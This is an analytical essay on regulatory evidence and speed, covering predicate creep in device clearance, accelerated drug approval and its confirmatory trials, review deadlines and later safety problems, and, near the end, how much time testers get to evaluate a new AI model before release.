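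Even if the first product in a chain was safe, small differences can add up. Suppose that a regulator accepts a new product if it is at most 2 percent riskier than its predicate on some measure, such as the share of implants that fail within five years. If every company uses the whole allowance, the second product is 2 percent riskier than the first, the third is 2 percent riskier than the second, and so on. In general, if *d* is the allowance and *n* the number of steps,

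largest excess over the first product = (1 + *d*)ⁿ − 1

The regulator could instead compare every new product with the same fully reviewed reference. The excess then never passes *d*, no matter how many products follow.

| Successor | Largest excess if compared with the previous product | Largest excess if compared with the fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2% | 2% |
| 5th | 10% | 2% |
| 10th | 22% | 2% |
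| 20th | 49% | 2% |
| 35th | 100% | 2% |

No single comparison in the middle column looks alarming. The twentieth company can truthfully say its product is almost identical to one already on sale.

This is the worst case, because companies also make products safer. If each step were equally likely to raise or lower the risk by 2 percent, the twentieth successor's risk would typically be within about 9 percent of the first product's. Drift is a serious problem when something pushes most changes the same way, such as cheaper materials or surgeons' demand for a larger ball.

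Risk can also rise faster from one product to the next than the official allowance suggests, because a regulator can't enforce a limit on differences too small for its tests to detect. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in hip implant failures from 3 to 3.3 percent, a trial would need about 53,000 patients in each group. If each product is compared only with its predecessor, and a 10 percent increase in risk goes unnoticed each time, the twentieth successor could be nearly seven times as risky as the original. Comparing every product with the original would limit the increase to about 10 percent, even with the same tests.

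Device law mostly allows the chain of predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, argues that vague definitions of intended use let much-altered and even novel devices through as equivalents. One recent rule slows this drift. A company can now get advance permission for specified changes to its device, but a later applicant who uses that device as a predicate must compare against the version from before the changes. If the FDA separately clears an updated version, however, that version can also serve as a predicate, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

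A fixed reference also has drawbacks. After enough changes in technology, comparing a new product with it may mean very little. Using it also holds new products to the standard of the year in which it passed. A regulator can address both problems by occasionally giving a newer product full review and making that product the reference.

Comparing a new product with an accepted one cannot reveal a hazard that the comparison does not measure. Suppose a regulator had compared every metal hip with one fully reviewed plastic-lined hip, but only on strength, fit and range of movement. The ASR XL, a metal hip, might have matched it on all three while shedding cobalt into the patient's blood. Joint registries caught the problem because they counted repeat operations whatever the cause, so nobody had to anticipate metal particles. But they could do this only after surgeons had implanted the hips.

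## Do the checks promised for after approval get done?

Joint registries identified the failing metal hips, but DePuy's clearance had never depended on registry results. Accelerated approval does require a later check, called a confirmatory trial. This requirement protects patients only if companies finish the trials and the FDA acts on bad results.

### The legal standard

The law lets the FDA rely on either a surrogate endpoint or a clinical result that doctors can measure before a patient dies or suffers irreversible harm. Either must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. Officials must also consider how severe and rare the disease is and what other treatments exist. Neither the FDA nor federal law defines "reasonably likely", according to Policy & Medicine's *HHS OIG Reviews FDA's Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab* (2025). Officials can therefore disagree about what the same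 numbers justify, as they did over eteplirsen.

Some surrogates, which Kaltenboeck and colleagues call validated, are good enough for ordinary approval. Their example is LDL cholesterol. Researchers have enough evidence that lowering it prevents heart disease for the FDA to approve a drug on that basis, with no confirmatory trial. Accelerated approval is for surrogates that have not yet been validated.

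When the FDA grants a drug accelerated approval, it and the company agree on dates for finishing the trial and reporting the results. The drug's label must tell doctors that the approval is accelerated. The FDA explains that companies often run the trial in patients at an earlier stage of treatment, because people who can already get the drug are hard to recruit. Success in that trial does not settle whether the drug helps the sicker patients for whom the FDA first approved it.

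### How a surrogate can mislead

In simplified form,

effect on survival = *s* × *k* + *e*

where *s* is how much the drug changes the surrogate, *k* is how much extra survival each unit of that change brings, and *e* is the effect of everything else the drug does to the body. The trial behind an accelerated approval measures *s*. The company and the FDA have to estimate *k* from other research, and a short trial may reveal little about *e*.

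Relying on correlation makes it easy to overestimate *k*. Patients whose tumours shrink may live longer partly because they were healthier to begin with. A tumour may also shrink for a while and then become resistant to treatment. The FDA needs to know whether a treatment that changes the surrogate also changes survival, and a correlation across many patients can't establish that. In Alzheimer's disease, companies tested eight antibodies in large trials. The antibodies were designed to clear amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, they cleared plaque well, but only two showed any sign of slowing mental decline.

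Side effects can also cancel a real gain. The FDA approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Four later trials failed to confirm the benefit, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues attribute the lack of any survival gain partly to deaths caused by the treatment. The FDA approved Oxbryta for sickle cell disease in 2019. Later data showed that patients taking it had more of the painful crises that the disease causes and a greater risk of death, and Pfizer withdrew it in 2024.

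Companies developing cancer drugs have traditionally tested the highest dose patients can tolerate, which made sense for older chemotherapy because the benefit rose with the toxicity. With newer targeted drugs, a higher dose may add side effects without much more benefit, so the FDA asked Amgen to study a lower dose of its lung cancer drug Lumakras.

Outside cancer, the published evidence for surrogates is thin. In a 2024 JAMA study, Joseph Ross of Yale and his colleagues looked for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, on 37 surrogates from the FDA's table of those it accepts for adults. Most of the surrogates lacked strong evidence of this kind, according to Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*. Ross said the team had concentrated on surrogates that the FDA considered validated.

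The FDA replied that it looks at far more than published meta-analyses, including its own internal analyses. That is fair, since a surrogate can be good without a published meta-analysis. Ross answered that the agency should publish its analyses. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which surrogates are well supported.

### What became of the approvals

Several groups have counted how many accelerated approvals the FDA later converted into ordinary ones. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group that supports accelerated approval, covers every disease in *30 Years of Accelerated Approval*. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers cancer approvals up to 2022. Ian Liu and colleagues published a third count in JAMA in 2024, limited to 46 cancer approvals from 2013 to 2017 so that every company had at least five years to finish its trial.

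| Count | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of Cancer Research, all diseases | 344 | 54% | 13% | 32% |
| *Factors in Time to Full Approval*, cancer | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Liu and colleagues, cancer, at least five years on | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

In the first row, the FDA has converted 81 percent of the approvals it has decided. That is arguably a good record for a test that only has to be "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. But the undecided cases may include more failures, because companies have little reason to hurry trials that could show a drug doesn't work.

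Liu and colleagues also checked the results of the confirmatory trials. By then, 43 percent of the 46 had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life, according to The ASCO Post's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Demonstrated Benefit Within 5 Years*. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) adds that the undecided trials had been running for a median of 6.3 years. The study covered only confirmatory trials, so longer follow-up or other evidence could raise the share with a proven benefit.

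Some confirmatory trials also run late. In 2022 the inspector general of HHS, the department that includes the FDA, found that 104 of the 278 drugs granted accelerated approval had unfinished confirmatory trials. Thirty-five of the trials were past their original completion dates, by more than a year and a half on average. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent over $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on drugs whose trials had missed their dates.

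The record may have improved since then. Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* found 24 required trials in the FDA's database that were overdue in January 2026. The median delay was 4.6 months, but seven trials were more than a year late, one of them by almost five years. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the inspector general's, which counted drug applications rather than trials and gave an average delay rather than a median. One of the overdue trials is for adagrasib, a lung cancer drug for which roughly 35,000 Americans would qualify.

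An even more encouraging article from July 2026, RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, reports that companies had completed the studies they owed for nearly nine in ten drugs. But that figure covers drugs approved by any route and commitments of many kinds, so it is weak evidence about confirmatory trials. Companies can also complete most of their studies but finish many late. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that its maker ran a further safety study. The study was supposed to look for liver damage, among other harms, but by late 2025 it had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage possibly or probably linked to the drug.

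A trial that finishes on time may have been designed to answer an easy question. Ravi Parikh, an oncologist at Emory University, and a colleague examined what the FDA required of companies after approval. Companies were more likely to report on time and win full approval when the FDA accepted looser endpoints. The rarity of the disease didn't seem to explain the leniency, which Parikh described as "a bit random".

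### Full approval without proof of longer or better life

Conversion to full approval doesn't always mean that a drug has been shown to help patients live longer or better. In Liu's group of 46 drugs, about 29 had gained full approval, but only about 20 had been shown to improve survival or quality of life. Even if all 20 were among the 29, the FDA had converted at least about nine without either kind of proof. Naci and colleagues report that in more than half of accelerated approvals, a surrogate measure was used both for the original approval and to confirm the benefit afterwards.

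In their Medicare data, about 80 percent of the patients had taken a drug for a use that the FDA later converted to full approval, but only 45 percent had taken one for a use that prolonged survival. So at least 35 percent of the patients, or some 62,000 people, took a drug for a use that gained full approval without being shown to prolong survival.

The FDA has some good reasons for accepting such results. When a patient in the comparison group gets worse, doctors often switch them to the new drug, so both groups end up taking it and a real difference in survival may shrink or disappear. Keeping a tumour from growing can also spare someone pain, even if they die no later. But the company could measure pain or quality of life, and Liu and colleagues counted drugs that improved quality of life.

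Full approval has never required proof that a drug extends survival. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* describes a 2026 JAMA study which found that most cancer approvals over two decades were ordinary approvals for additional uses, based on surrogate endpoints. The companies therefore had no duty under the accelerated approval rules to run a confirmatory trial. Accelerated approval does require one, so giving these drugs full approval instead could leave patients with less evidence.

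The FDA sometimes converts an accelerated approval to full approval even though the confirmatory trial failed. In the confirmatory trial of the Duchenne treatment Elevidys, boys who received it improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point scale of movement, compared with 1.9 points for boys on placebo. The difference could easily have been chance. Some secondary measures, such as time to stand up, looked better, and families said these mattered to them. The FDA granted full approval for boys who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. In November 2025 Sarepta, which makes Elevidys, reported that two of its other Duchenne drugs had done no better than placebo on a stair-climbing test after 96 weeks. It still intends to seek full approval for them.

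### Makena

Makena was a hormone injection for women who had already given birth prematurely. The FDA approved it in 2011 because women who took it in a trial were less likely to deliver before 37 weeks. This was a sensible surrogate because babies born later are usually healthier, but the trial had not shown that the babies did better. The agency approved it despite concerns among its reviewers or outside advisers, according to Fierce Pharma's *Government watchdog recommends tweaks to FDA accelerated approval program*.

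The confirmatory trial took eight years. In 2019 it showed, in about 1,700 women, that Makena neither prevented early births nor improved the health of newborns. Makena's defenders argued, perhaps rightly, that the participants had been at lower risk than the American women who used the drug. But most participants lived in Russia and Ukraine, partly because early approval had let American women get the drug without joining the trial.

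The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug in October 2020. The company contested the proposal, which gave it the right to a hearing. The hearing took place two years later, and the final decision came in April 2023. Women had taken the drug for eight years before anyone knew that it didn't work, and they could still get it for another four years.

### Aducanumab

Biogen stopped its two large trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, sold as Aduhelm, in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. It later examined a fuller set of data and reported that patients on a high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly. The other trial showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA's advisers voted against approval.

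On June 7, 2021, the agency approved the drug anyway, using the accelerated lane, on the grounds that it cleared amyloid. Regulators normally use a surrogate to predict clinical results that are years away. Here Biogen had already measured whether patients' minds declined more slowly, which is the left-hand side of the equation above, and the advisers had found the results unconvincing. The FDA relied on the surrogate, *s*, instead. Three of the advisers resigned.

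Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare limited coverage to patients taking part in studies that would produce evidence. Some people criticised Medicare for demanding data that the FDA had not required, but the decision kept most older patients from taking an unproven drug with serious side effects. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial early, so the trial never established whether the drug worked.

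The affair prompted the inspector general to check whether the FDA had treated other drugs the same way. The resulting report, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, compared the agency's handling of 24 accelerated approvals with its recommended or usual practice. It raised concerns about three: aducanumab, Makena and eteplirsen. The FDA had approved all three over objections from its own reviewers or advisers. For two, it had relied on analyses that were not in the company's original plan, which is risky because someone who tries enough analyses will usually find one that looks good.

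BioCentury's *HHS OIG highlights flaws in three accelerated approvals* (2025) emphasises that the inspector general found no malfeasance and no systemic problem. This finding only partly supports the FDA, because the investigators were checking procedure, and an agency can follow its usual procedure and still approve a drug that doesn't work. They recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to its internal council on accelerated approval. The FDA disagreed, and in May 2026 the inspector general closed the recommendation unimplemented.

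### How many patients took drugs that failed

Parikh and another group of colleagues measured how often patients received such drugs. They studied five cancer uses of Tecentriq, Keytruda and Opdivo that the FDA had approved by the accelerated route and that were later removed from the label after negative trials. They searched the health records of 4,342 patients with those cancers from 2016 to 2022. According to RAPS's *Study: Certain cancer drugs saw widespread use before accelerated approval withdrawal*, a median of 46 months passed between approval and withdrawal. In that time, doctors chose one of these drugs in 26 percent of the treatments they started.

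Naci and colleagues estimated that 17 percent of Medicare patients who took a cancer drug approved through the expedited lane took it for a use that was later withdrawn. That share is higher than it would be for cancer patients in general, because the researchers picked cancers in which a drug had failed.

Some doctors stopped choosing the failing drugs before the FDA acted. The drugs' share of new treatments fell from 35.5 percent before the negative results were published to 15.7 percent between publication and withdrawal, though for stomach cancer it was still 39 percent. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes a similar decline in a study of four withdrawn uses. In that study, the FDA label took between 1 and 47 months to change after the negative results.

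Doctors seem to care more about whether they can prescribe a drug than whether it has passed its confirmatory trial. In a study of 29 uses of cancer drugs, Parikh's team found that prescribing rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval and 1 point after full approval. A company that already has nearly all the patients it will get has little to gain from a successful trial, and it could lose a lot if the trial fails.

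### The 2022 reform and its use

Congress responded to the Aduhelm affair in late 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The act also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug and set up the internal council. But most of these powers are optional. One commentator quoted by KMUW (2023) said the law "allows the FDA to do things but doesn't require" it to.

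Companies tend to confirm a drug's benefit sooner when the trial is already running at approval. In a 2018 analysis of cancer drugs, confirmation took a median of 3.1 years in those cases and 5.5 years otherwise. A later study found that trials begun after approval took a median of 18.5 months to start. Under its recent guidance, the FDA will normally count a trial as under way only if enrolment has begun, the target date is realistic and the company is making progress.

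The agency has already made an exception for Forzinity, Stealth's drug for Barth syndrome. It received accelerated approval in September 2025, although its confirmatory trial did not have to start enrolling until early 2026. Stealth had planned to pay for the trial by selling a voucher for faster review of another drug, but it would receive the voucher only if Forzinity was approved. Because the disease has so few patients and Stealth was short of money, insisting on an earlier start might have left patients without the drug. But small companies with rare-disease drugs are also the most likely to struggle with a trial later.

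The FDA has used its faster withdrawal procedure in one contested case, withdrawing Pepaxto in seven months. AHCJ's *Why journalists should scrutinize the FDA's accelerated drug approval process* quotes Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research, who considered that decision relatively easy. The agency has yet to use the procedure against a drug with a large and determined following, and it avoided the procedure altogether with Elevidys.

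The reform also gets some credit that belongs to an earlier effort. The FDA's cancer centre began reviewing overdue and failed approvals in 2020, and companies started withdrawing uses that December. By May 2026, the FDA's *Withdrawn* list of cancer approvals had 31 entries, 23 of them from 2021 or later. Most of those, 14, came in 2021 and 2022, before Congress passed the act. Five came in 2024 and none in 2025. The act may still have made companies more willing to withdraw uses without a dispute.

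The latest withdrawal came on September 30, 2026, when the FDA ended its approval of Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that had grown despite chemotherapy. It had approved this use in June 2020 because tumours shrank. In the confirmatory trial, patients taking Zepzelca alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 on older chemotherapy (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). Severe side effects were much less common with Zepzelca, at 35 percent against 64 percent, so some patients might still have preferred it. Jazz, the manufacturer, had announced the result on June 12 and agreed with the FDA to the withdrawal. The drug remains on sale for another use, which is supported by a separate trial.

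### Do withdrawals show the system working?

Defenders of the lane regard such withdrawals as a success. They argue that some drugs approved on uncertain evidence will fail, and that the confirmatory trial is there so those drugs can be removed. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed often cited Avastin as a case where the process had worked, although its maker fought the withdrawal for a year. The FDA adds that a failed trial does not always mean the drug is ineffective. It sometimes leaves a drug on sale after a failed trial while the company runs another, which is known as a "dangling" approval.

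This defence depends on how long the failed drugs stay approved. That period is easier to judge when split into the time taken to get an answer and the time taken to act on it. The dates below come from the FDA's list, Kaltenboeck and colleagues, Attobrah, and Mezher's *Industry-wide accelerated approval review yields four withdrawals* (2021).

| Drug and use | Approval to failed trial | Failed trial to withdrawal |
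|---|---|---|
| Makena, premature birth | 8 years | 4 years |
| Tecentriq, bladder cancer | about 1 year | about 4 years |
| Opdivo, small cell lung cancer | under 5 months | about 2 years |
| Imfinzi, bladder cancer | nearly 3 years | about 1 year |
| Ocaliva, liver disease | about 8 years | about 1 year |
| Zepzelca, small cell lung cancer | 6 years | under 4 months |

Tecentriq's time in the last column is so long because the FDA accepted a second trial in place of the failed one. Roche gave up the approval before that trial had reported on survival. Ocaliva stayed on sale after its advisory panel and the FDA found the evidence inadequate for full approval, and left the market only when further safety problems emerged. Zepzelca was withdrawn quickly, but patients had already been taking it for six years. Faster procedures can shorten only the times in the last column, and for several of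 these drugs most of the delay was in the middle column.

Supporters of the reforms cite a fall in the time to withdrawal for cancer drugs from 9.5 years to 3.2. Much of that fall comes from how the drugs are grouped. The two figures appear to compare drugs approved before 2014 with drugs approved since, because grouping the FDA's list that way gives medians of 9.5 and 3.3 years. A drug approved in 2019 and withdrawn after ten years won't count towards the second figure until 2029, so the recent group includes only the quicker withdrawals so far. Grouping by date of withdrawal avoids this problem. The eight uses withdrawn before 2021 had spent a median of 6.3 years on the market, and the 24 withdrawn since then, including Zepzelca, a median of 3.8. Even that comparison slightly overstates the improvement, because the FDA had a larger number of new approvals to withdraw in the later period.

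If failed drugs stay on the market for a median of 3.8 years, the lane would still be well ahead in the earlier example, where it broke even at ten years. But the benefits are less certain than the FDA suggests. It reports that cancer patients get drugs a median of 3.1 years sooner, which is also the median time from accelerated to full approval. If the FDA is using that interval to measure the time saved, a company that delays its trial makes the lane look more valuable. The drug might have reached patients earlier by the ordinary route, because the company would have needed the trial result to sell it.

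Other estimates of the benefit don't depend on that number. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate of 263,000 years of life gained among 911,000 cancer patients by 2022, or about three and a half months each. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the drugs it studied had better results in ordinary practice than existing treatments did. Three of the four researchers work for Genentech, which sells such drugs, and patients who get a new drug may differ from those who don't. Still, both studies fit with Naci's finding that a few very good drugs account for most of the gain.

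The withdrawal figures also leave out drugs such as Folotyn and eteplirsen, which are still on sale without a confirmatory result. Under the new law, Medical Xpress (2024) reports, the FDA can act faster against companies that miss their commitments, so it doesn't have to wait for a trial to fail. Roche gave up an approval for the thyroid cancer drug Gavreto in 2023 because it could not feasibly run the confirmatory trial, while the FDA has let Sarepta keep selling eteplirsen.

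## Does a shorter clock let more hazards through?

People often discuss accelerated approval and priority review together as "speed", but one cuts the evidence and the other only the time to read it, so they can fail in different ways. In simplified form,

chance of catching a hazard = *v* × *n*

where *v* is the chance that some sign of the hazard is visible in the company's application, and *n* is the chance that a reviewer notices it. Smaller and shorter trials lower *v*, and a shorter clock lowers *n*.

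Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of the hazards an application shows signs of when they have ten months, and 80 percent when they have six. If the application shows signs of 60 out of 100 hazards, the shorter review cuts the number caught from 54 to 48. If it shows signs of only 20, the number falls from 18 to 16. Shortening the review therefore makes the most difference when the application shows signs of many hazards.

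### The clock that Congress set

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no binding time limit for reviewing a new drug. The first user-fee act set one, starting on the day a company submitted its application. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) describes how the limit worked. Reviewers had six months for a priority drug and 12 for a standard one, cut to 10 after 1997. The agency had to finish nine in ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees, which paid for staff. Once a drug missed its deadline, it could no longer count towards the year's target, so officials had much less reason to hurry.

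The law shortened the time for review, but the fees also paid for more reviewers. It also changed when they made decisions. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, estimating the rate of approval in each month among drugs still under review. For priority drugs under the new law, the rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law, the rate was lower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth.

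Reviewers can also meet a deadline by rejecting a drug and handing the work back to the company, so a deadline doesn't force them to approve a dangerous drug. It could still lead to mistakes if they feel more pressure to approve than to reject, and those mistakes would reduce the large gains that Philipson and colleagues credited to faster review.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In 2008 Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a test of this in the New England Journal of Medicine. They compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They looked for three later signs of trouble: a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label), or a manufacturer's decision to stop selling one of the drug's dosage forms.

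The FDA found mistakes in the original study's data, and Carpenter published revised figures that July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the original study had found that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before their deadlines, and 3 percent of the others, later had a safety withdrawal or a new boxed warning. The revised figures were 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had "missed a whole bunch" itself.

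Fifteen percent of 88 drugs is about 13. At the other group's rate, the number would have been about four, so the deadline effect depends on roughly nine drugs. If four of the 13 did not belong on the list, chance could plausibly explain the remaining gap, which is why the two sides argued so hard over individual warnings.

The FDA found a "somewhat greater rate of withdrawals" among drugs approved near the review deadline, but said the difference could easily be due to chance. In *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals*, Doshi (2017) calls that analysis irreproducible and asks the agency to repeat it with another decade of data.

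Carpenter and colleagues extended the study to drugs approved up to 2007. They controlled for the disease, priority status, the number of existing treatments for the disease and the company's experience. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline, which would turn a 5 percent risk into about 15 percent. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high, though withdrawals are so rare that this figure is bound to be imprecise.

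In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. When they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was partly defending its own record. He also co-wrote *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (2017) with Schick, Miller and colleagues. That study used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and again found no link between the timing of approval and later safety problems. It concluded that reviewers probably could not have seen these problems in the applications. In the terms above, that would mean *v* was close to zero and more time would not have helped. But the study had only 11 withdrawals and 30 boxed warnings to analyse, so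 it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, who were not part of this dispute, also found that safety events were more common among drugs approved near a deadline. They followed 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of 11.7 years, according to Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*. About a third had at least one safety withdrawal, new boxed warning or FDA safety communication. These events were also more common among drugs with accelerated approval.

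Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval* reports that the same study found significantly fewer events among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, which counts against the view that speed itself is dangerous. A review may be fast because the application was clean, whereas officials rushing to meet a deadline may still have doubts when they approve a drug. Fast reviews and last-minute approvals overlap, because a priority drug approved on its six-month deadline also counts as reviewed in under 200 days.

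### Why December approvals are useful evidence

Even if drugs approved near the deadline cause more safety problems, the deadline may not be the cause. Officials can approve easy cases early and refuse hopeless ones, so the drugs still under review at the end may have been riskier to begin with.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this difficulty by looking at when in the year drugs were approved. December accounts for 15 percent of US drug approvals, almost twice its share of the year, and approvals also rise at the end of each month and in the week before Thanksgiving. No rule requires these increases. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers are finishing pending work before a break. Officials trying to improve the FDA's annual figures would hurry in September, when its reporting year ends.

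Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, in both the United States and the European Union. With controls for disease and year, the US data fit anything from no difference to about 50 percent more reports. The European range is roughly 6 to 32 percent more. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving had more reports in the United States but not in Europe, as one would expect if American reviewers were rushing to finish before the holiday.

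Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and the American result held after controls for how widely people used each drug. Drugs whose deadline fell in December had no more reports than the rest, which counts against the idea that companies timed risky applications to come due in a busy month. The excess appeared only in drugs that the FDA approved in December, and it was larger in years when December was busier.

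This is better evidence of harm from haste than the deadline studies offer, because a calendar date has less to do with how difficult a drug is to review. But anyone can file an adverse-effect report, and the drug may not be the cause, so the paper's estimate of deaths is very rough. Multiplying 77 December approvals a year in the two markets by about 1,200 reports for a typical drug and a 20 percent excess gives around 18,500 extra reports. About 7.6 percent of US reports involve a death, which implies about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise the total to 9,000.

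A rushed reviewer can do harm even when a drug deserves approval, because the FDA also decides the dose, the permitted uses and the warnings. A tired official may miss a dangerous interaction with another medicine. Carpenter and colleagues suspected that labels and safety plans suffer most because officials settle them last. If so, a second look at the label would fix much of the problem. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar, a "holding tank" in which drugs approved during a rush get one more review in early January.

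They also concede that hurried approval could do more good than harm if regulators are normally too cautious. But that would be a reason to relax the standard all year, not just before Christmas.

### Are urgent drugs riskier anyway?

It is harder to separate the effect of speed from other factors in studies that compare whole programmes. In 2017 Mostaghim and colleagues matched 96 drugs from the FDA's expedited programmes with non-expedited drugs of the same therapeutic class, approved within three years of them. The expedited drugs had a 48 percent higher rate of changes to boxed warnings and contraindications, the parts of a label that cover a drug's most serious dangers and who must not take it. The plausible range for that figure was wide, from 7 to 106 percent. Very few of the changes to boxed warnings described a lower risk.

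Matching by class accounts for some differences between drugs, but not for urgency. The expedited drugs were for sicker patients or offered something new, and doctors know least about new kinds of drug. Most also had a shorter review, and some had less evidence behind them. Any of these could explain the 48 percent.

Doshi considers a more favorable explanation, that the FDA finds more to warn about in expedited drugs because it monitors them more closely. He doubts this because priority review requires no extra monitoring after approval. He adds that closer monitoring would not show that the agency was right to expedite the drugs.

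Zhu and Liu (2022), in *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs*, came closer to isolating the effect of a shorter review. Of 338 drugs approved between 2007 and 2017, 55 had priority review and no other programme, so they had a shorter review but no formal reduction in evidence. Their rate of first safety events of any kind was 40 percent lower than that of standard drugs. Their rate of serious events was 37 percent higher, but the uncertainty range runs from a third lower to nearly three times as high, which rules out only very large effects in either direction.

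Drugs in three or more programmes had about four times the standard rate of serious events. All of them had been through at least two programmes that change how a company develops a drug or what it has to prove. Zhu and Liu conclude that changes to the evidence probably matter more than changes to the review. Their other results fit this conclusion, but only three drugs had accelerated approval alone, so they could not test thin evidence separately, as they did priority review.

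They also found no sign that drugs with longer reviews were safer. But they measured from the first submission to the final approval, and a long review often includes months in which the company was fixing a problem. The finding therefore doesn't show that extra review time is useless.

Selection could bias these comparisons in either direction. The FDA may give priority to unusually strong applications, as Zhu and Liu suggest, which would hide some of the harm from faster review. Or priority drugs may be riskier by nature, which would make faster review look more harmful than it is. In Schick, Miller and colleagues' study, priority drugs were 3.5 times as likely to later get a boxed warning, although the length of the review made no detectable difference.

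A count with no comparison group is even less helpful. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of the 52 drugs it covered later had some FDA safety action. That share may not be unusually high, since 93 percent of all the drugs in Zhu and Liu's study had some safety event, on a broader definition that included minor label changes.

### Reviews in one or two months

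In 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, launched a pilot with a much shorter clock. The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher promised a decision in one to two months. McGovern (2026), in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*, describes how it worked. A drug qualified by serving one of five national priorities, and a council from several disciplines reviewed it. The company could submit its application in parts and had more contact with officials. It could not sell the voucher, unlike the one Stealth hoped to earn with its Barth syndrome drug.

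Peter Stein, who used to run the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the shortened timetable was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. His complaint is understandable, since an application can run to 100,000 pages. But reviewers who receive parts of an application early can start reading before the official clock starts, so their reading time may fall by less than the official review time does.

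Barrie (2026) reports in *FDA puts commissioner's priority voucher framework on ice* that experts also repeatedly questioned how the agency chose which drugs received vouchers. The agency had awarded 22 when Makary left in May 2026 and has awarded none since. Liu (2026) writes in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA has quietly shelved the pilot, while HHS maintains that it continues.

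It is too early to say whether the vouchers made drugs less safe. Among drugs in Zhu and Liu's data that had a serious safety event, the median time to the first one was 2.3 years, and no voucher drug has been on sale under the scheme for that long. There are also too few voucher drugs to detect even a tripled risk with confidence. If the risk were 5 percent, about one of the 22 drugs would probably have a serious safety event, and if haste had tripled that risk, about three would.

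### How long testers get with an AI model

A short deadline harms the review of an AI model more than the review of a drug. A company finishes its drug trials before the FDA's clock starts, so a faster review doesn't change the evidence. But testers of an AI model produce much of their evidence during the review. When they have less time, they run fewer tests and put less effort into elicitation, so both *v* and *n* fall.

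In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model before its planned release. Two years earlier, GPT-4's testers had six months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testing had revealed some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

Both points could be right. Suppose testers are equally likely to find a given hazard on any day, and would take *m* days to find it on average. Then

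chance of finding it within *t* days = 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*)

The EU code of practice suggests that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is suitable for most evaluations. The table compares four weeks with one week and six months for a hazard that takes testers 60 days to find on average, both without automation and with automation that makes them four times as fast.

| Time for testing | Found, if the average is 60 days | Found, if the average is 15 days |
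|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 11% | 37% |
| 4 weeks | 37% | 85% |
| 6 months | 95% | over 99% |

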